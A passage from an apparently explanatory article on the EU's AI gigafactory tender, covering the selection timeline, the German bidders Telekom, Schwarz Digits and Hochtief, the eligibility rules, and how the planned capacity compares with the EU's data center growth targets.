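The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The June slides allow about seven weeks for checking and ranking the bids, which would mean a decision in mid-February for Lot 2 and late March for Lot 1. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for opening. If the winners sign in spring 2027 and use the full 18 months, the first sites will open in autumn 2028 instead. Phase 2 would come later, up to a year after the EU has the money for it.

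Telekom and its partners set up the much smaller Munich center in only eight months, but they did not have to wait for a tender. The wait for the gigafactories will be at least two or three years, which Michel Boutouil of Polarise had called too long.

### The German contenders

The German government wants at least one gigafactory in Germany, and it may not be able to get two. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that the sites will probably be in at least seven member states. At most seven bids can win, so each of those countries would get only one unless some projects cross borders. The German bidders are therefore competing mainly with one another, and Höttges's wish for "one gigafactory or several" in Germany is optimistic.

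If Telekom builds a gigafactory, it would be in Bavaria. Höttges said that many issues were still open, but that neither the site nor the electricity was the limiting factor. He said the center could reach more than 100 megawatts, which both lots require. He also said that Germany absolutely needs a gigafactory, while Telekom doesn't need one but wants one if it can make money with it. Telekom is already planning a third step after the Munich expansion, so it could keep growing in smaller stages without the EU.

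The Munich center would help Telekom qualify. According to the June slides, a consortium must have built and operated an AI center of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years and earned at least €5 million from a range of customers. The Munich center has three to four times that power, and the Soofi contract alone is probably worth more than €5 million. Few other German companies can meet all these requirements.

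Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the retail group that owns Lidl, is the other large contender. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) listed it alongside Telekom when the tender opened. The details of its plan are not public. The group is building a large data center in Lübbenau, almost certainly the €11 billion investment in Brandenburg that Karsten Wildberger mentioned in the Bundestag. If so, it has a site and a lot of money, and its supermarkets could use some of the computing power.

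The third bid, which the Essen construction group Hochtief was preparing in October, may already be failing. On December 3, Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* relayed a story from the business newspaper Handelsblatt that Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos had left Hochtief's consortium. Handelsblatt relied on three insiders, and none of the companies would comment. It is not known why the two left or whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

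The loss would be serious for Hochtief. As a construction company, it can build a data center, but the rules also call for experience in running one and selling its services, which Ionos in particular could have contributed. Hochtief would have less than four weeks to find a replacement before the deadline for the large sites.

The report links Hochtief to Lot 2. According to the June slides, each country must choose one lot, so Germany may have committed its money to a large site. If it has, Telekom would also have to decide by December 30, unless EuroHPC JU moves the date again.

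### Tripling Europe's data center capacity

The EU also hopes to triple its overall data center capacity within five to seven years, according to Shelton, which means growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. Even if it reaches this target, Europe's share of the world's computing power will fall if capacity grows faster elsewhere.

The gigafactories would contribute only a small part of this. At the minimum power for phase 2, all seven together would have 930 megawatts. Germany's existing data centers alone have about three gigawatts, so tripling the EU's capacity means adding more than six. In chips, the minimum for all seven is

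4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 H100 equivalents.

The Stargate site in Texas, with its 450,000 planned Blackwell chips, would have more computing power than all seven gigafactories at their minimum sizes. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but the cap on EU funding does not increase if they do.

Most of the new capacity will therefore have to come from other data centers, and American companies may rent much of it. Open Future cites a Commission assessment that data center operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because this lets the operators recover their investment sooner. The EU could reach its target this way and become more dependent on American providers.
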